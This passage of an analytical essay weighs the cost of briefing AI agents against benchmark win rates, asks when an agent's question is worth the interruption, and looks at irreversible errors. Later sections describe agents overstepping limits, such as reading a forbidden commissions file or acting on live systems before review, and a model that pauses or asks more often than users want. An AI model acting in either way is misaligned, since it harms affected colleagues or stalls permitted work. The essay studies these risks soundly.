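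The formula also treats everyone's time as equally valuable. GPT-5 saved about $54 per task, not counting the cost of briefing, which is roughly an hour of the professionals' pay. If the sales manager earns twice as much as the analyst who would otherwise write the report, saving an hour of the analyst's pay covers only half an hour of the manager's explanations.

### The same calculation with 2026 win rates

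Win rates have risen considerably since GPT-5. In a 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues put the best model at roughly 74 percent, counting ties. OpenAI later reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5. The table repeats the calculation with the 2025 human and review times, on the assumption that the last three models take as long as GPT-5.

| Model | Wins or ties | Minutes left for briefing | Minutes saved if no task failed |
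|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | −60 | 354 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 44 | 246 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 158 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 211 | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 229 | 61 |

This is only an illustration, because review time may also have changed. Better work may be quicker to accept, but any remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

The last column shows the most time that further briefing could save if it prevented every failure. With GPT-5.5, a principal could spend almost four hours on a briefing and still save time over doing the task alone, but briefing beyond GDPval's own prompts could save at most 61 minutes on average. The real gain would be smaller, because failure to follow instructions was still the most common reason for losing in the 2026 poster, and more instructions are unlikely to fix that. A briefing can add more to an ordinary request, which leaves out much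 more than a GDPval prompt does.

The published scores for newer models can't be used in the formula because they give no value for w. They rank the models but don't show how often a professional's work would be better. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) uses GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation of the benchmark that rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, which on the usual Elo scale means a judge would prefer Sol's work to GPT-5.5's about 81 percent of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026), which adapted the benchmark, put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below Sol.

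### Briefing in advance or correcting a draft

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a professional who keeps requesting new drafts until one is good enough, rather than doing the task alone after the first rejection. The average time is then (M + R) / w, or 291 minutes with GPT-5, which leaves 113 minutes for briefing instead of 44.

This version assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. That is reasonable for careless mistakes but not for missing context. Just as models often wrote ten matching programs from one vague description, an agent that took the sales figures from the dashboard because nobody had mentioned the ledger will probably do so again unless someone corrects it.

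Corrections make a long initial briefing less valuable. Suppose one round of corrections always fixed the work and took no time to write. A failed first draft would then add 113.5 minutes of model and review time instead of 404 minutes of human work. Each percentage point of win rate would save just over a minute, so an hour of briefing would have to raise the win rate by about 53 points instead of 15 to save as much time as it took.

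The longer the review takes, the more it is worth writing in advance. If the manager can tell from the first page that the report uses the wrong source, a rough request and one correction may be quicker than a careful briefing. But if the mistake takes two hours to find, adding a sentence about the ledger to the request is a much better use of time.

### One briefing for many tasks

A principal who delegates similar tasks can reuse most of the briefing. If 44 minutes are available to brief each task, a briefing shared by 20 tasks can take nearly 15 hours. An hour spent on that briefing comes to only 3 minutes per task, so it is worthwhile if it raises the win rate by about 0.7 points, instead of the 15 needed when the hour goes to a single task.

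In GDPval, for example, the formatting instructions that stopped GPT-5 from producing black squares raised its win rate by 5 points, which is worth about 20 minutes per task at the 2025 figures. Few people would write several paragraphs about fonts and page checks for a single document, but the researchers wrote them once, and the instructions apply to almost any task that ends in a document or a set of slides.

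A briefing can't be reused indefinitely, because parts of it go out of date. The financial year will still end in January next quarter, but the boss may no longer be deciding whether to hire. Someone also has to maintain a shared briefing, which took Vasilopoulos one to two hours a week. Twenty quarterly reports take five years, and by then the merged regions will no longer matter and the model will have changed several times. The calculation works better for short reports that the office produces several times a week.

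A gain of 0.7 points is also far too small to measure. Khatri estimated that detecting even a 10-point difference takes 120 to 200 tasks. So the manager will have to judge from experience whether a sentence is likely to prevent an occasional failure.

### Where onboarding and excess time enter

A human estimate of missing context can enter the formula in two places, and H is the simpler of the two. If the principal would otherwise do the task personally, H is the time an insider needs. If the principal would otherwise hire an outsider, H also includes the extra time the outsider would need.

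Whether a briefing is worth writing can depend on who would otherwise do the task. In METR's contractor experiment, Issue 1 took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and o1's average score on it was 0.875. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review a submission. If we treat the score as a success rate and ignore the model's own time, delegating the issue when a maintainer would otherwise fix it leaves 0.875 × 5 − 3.5 minutes for briefing, or less than one minute. If a contractor would otherwise fix it, the same calculation leaves 67 minutes.

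The other place is the gain in w. Let s be the share of failures that come from missing context. A briefing that supplied all of the context would then save

value of a full briefing = s · (1 − w) · H

Nobody has measured s for ordinary work, so a principal might estimate it from human newcomers. The new analyst in the sales office took five weeks to finish 29 short reports that a colleague would have finished in 2.9 weeks, so 42 percent of the time was excess. An established analyst writes 10 reports in a 40-hour week, or one every 240 minutes. If an agent succeeds 40 percent of the time and 42 percent of its failures come from missing context, a full briefing is worth 0.42 × 0.6 × 240, or about 60 minutes per report.

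Any error in the estimate of s changes the estimated value of the briefing proportionally. If half of the analyst's slowness came from learning common tools that the agent already knows, s falls to 21 percent and the briefing is worth 30 minutes. A manager who spent 45 minutes on it for a single report would lose 15 minutes instead of gaining 15. But if the manager uses the same briefing for 20 reports, it takes just over 2 minutes per report and saves time overall unless the estimate of s is more than about 27 times too high.

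A rough proxy is therefore good enough for work that recurs often, as long as the missing context is the same each time. For a single task, the proxy can easily be wrong, and the principal would learn more by asking the agent what it needs to know.

### When a question is worth the interruption

A question does the same job as a sentence in the briefing, except that the principal supplies the information only when the agent needs it. The agent should ask if

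p · L > c

where p is the chance that its guess is wrong, L is the cost of the resulting error, and c is the cost of the interruption. This is a simple version of the comparison that Dong and colleagues recommend. It assumes that the answer will settle the matter.

Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that "the usual data" doesn't mean the ledger, using the wrong source would lead to an hour of rework, and answering a question takes the manager 5 minutes. Guessing then leads to an expected 18 minutes of rework, so the analyst should ask. If an old report lowers the chance to 5 percent, the expected rework is 3 minutes and the analyst should go ahead. The expected rework equals the manager's 5 minutes when the chance is about 8 percent.

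LHAW's results give a rough idea of what a typical question is worth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved an average of 0.17 additional tasks per question. If each task would take a person an hour, each question was worth about 10 minutes of that person's work. GPT-5.2 solved only 0.07 additional tasks per question, so each of its questions was worth about 4 minutes.

The time lost to an interruption is harder to estimate. In the 2026 study where people described photographs to a model, a round with the trained model took 440 seconds and included an average of 2.8 questions. Answering each question therefore took at most about two and a half minutes on average, since the round also included writing the first request. But the participants had no other work to return to. A manager in a meeting loses more than the time it takes to type an answer, and an agent that stops to ask a question at six in the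 evening may not get a reply until morning.

Frequent questions also make later ones less useful. In the Model Spec, OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could get them used to approving everything automatically. Someone whose agent asks about fonts may quickly say yes when it later asks about deleting a database.

### Errors that cannot be undone

The rule works tolerably well when the worst outcome is an hour of rework, but it fails for constraints whose violation can't be undone. GDPval's formula has the same problem. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Experts classed about 3 percent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is about 1.8 percent of all its work. If each of those mistakes did harm equivalent to more than about 40 hours of work, they would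 cancel the average saving of 44 minutes.

In GDPval, a reviewer could catch most of these failures before anyone used the work. An agent that sends emails or changes live systems can do damage before the review starts. Redoing the task would not undo that damage, so the cost of failure is no longer H.

The agent doesn't know L if nobody has told it what is at stake, so it may not ask about a dangerous action even when L is large enough to justify asking. Its estimate of p may be even worse. An agent that has never heard of the rule about commissions sees no chance of breaking it, so it estimates p · L as zero however much harm the disclosure would do. This is consistent with AM-Bench, where agents asked least often when the constraints were missing.

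It also matters who is affected. An interruption takes the manager's time, but an error would mostly harm the colleagues whose pay becomes public. If the head of finance must approve the figures, neither the agent nor the manager has the right to decide that saving five minutes is worth the risk.

A task specification should therefore begin with what the agent is least likely to ask about and least able to repair. For the quarterly report, a sensible order would be:

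1. Prohibitions and approvals: "Don't open the commissions file. Nothing leaves the department until the head of finance has approved the figures."
2. What the agent may change: "Save the report in this quarter's folder and leave the other files alone."
3. Facts that it would probably get wrong without noticing: "Use the ledger export, because the dashboard still counts cancelled orders."
4. The purpose: "My boss will read the first page to decide whether to hire for the northern office."

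The target comes second because an unclear target was the most dangerous gap in UnderSpecBench. The list can omit most formatting details, since models usually guess them correctly and mistakes are easy to fix. The list takes a few minutes to write, well within the 44 minutes that GPT-5 left on an average GDPval task.

The manager will still forget some rules. Restricting the agent's access to files covers some of them, and so does a general instruction to describe any irreversible action before taking it. OpenAI suggests recording such limits in a fixed form, with fields for the tools allowed, the deadline, the maximum cost and any other restrictions. If the agent can't finish within those limits, it should tell the user and ask for broader ones.

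### OpenAI's guidance on asking and proceeding

OpenAI's public guidance follows roughly the same logic as the rule for questions. Under the Model Spec of October 2025, a model that is unsure what the user wants should give an answer that works under several readings, or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask for clarification if appropriate. It should avoid trivial questions by assuming that the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want. When it acts as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, it should also minimise any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

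OpenAI says the model should lean towards asking before any risky action if the instruction may not fit what the user otherwise seems to want, if the user may have made a slip, such as leaving out a "not", or if it is unclear who wrote the instruction. In other cases, the model can often take a reversible action instead. Asked to delete old promotional emails, it could offer to archive them, and it could show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

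In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI argues that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more independently. OpenAI therefore doesn't expect better models to make such guidance unnecessary.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that in Codex the model can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, the model makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. This removes most of the waiting from c, though the user still has to read and answer the question.

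The model also asks for clarification more often than its predecessors. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, notes that the model may stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. Unclear or conflicting instructions in a file can also make it pause early, so a carelessly written briefing can cause interruptions instead of preventing them.

The guide offers sample prompts for developers who want fewer pauses. One is an instruction to finish all the work the model already has permission for before asking anything, so that the user approves a concrete result at the end. This suits a principal who finds it easier to react to a draft than to answer abstract questions, and one review can replace several interruptions.

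The same prompt tells the model that it doesn't need permission for reversible tasks or read-only actions, and that it shouldn't add approval steps because of hypothetical risks. This is reasonable for most work, but it would probably discourage questions about rules the principal forgot to mention. For example, opening the commissions file is a read-only action, but nobody can undo it once the figures are in the report. A principal who uses this prompt should name the files the agent must not read, or block its access to them.
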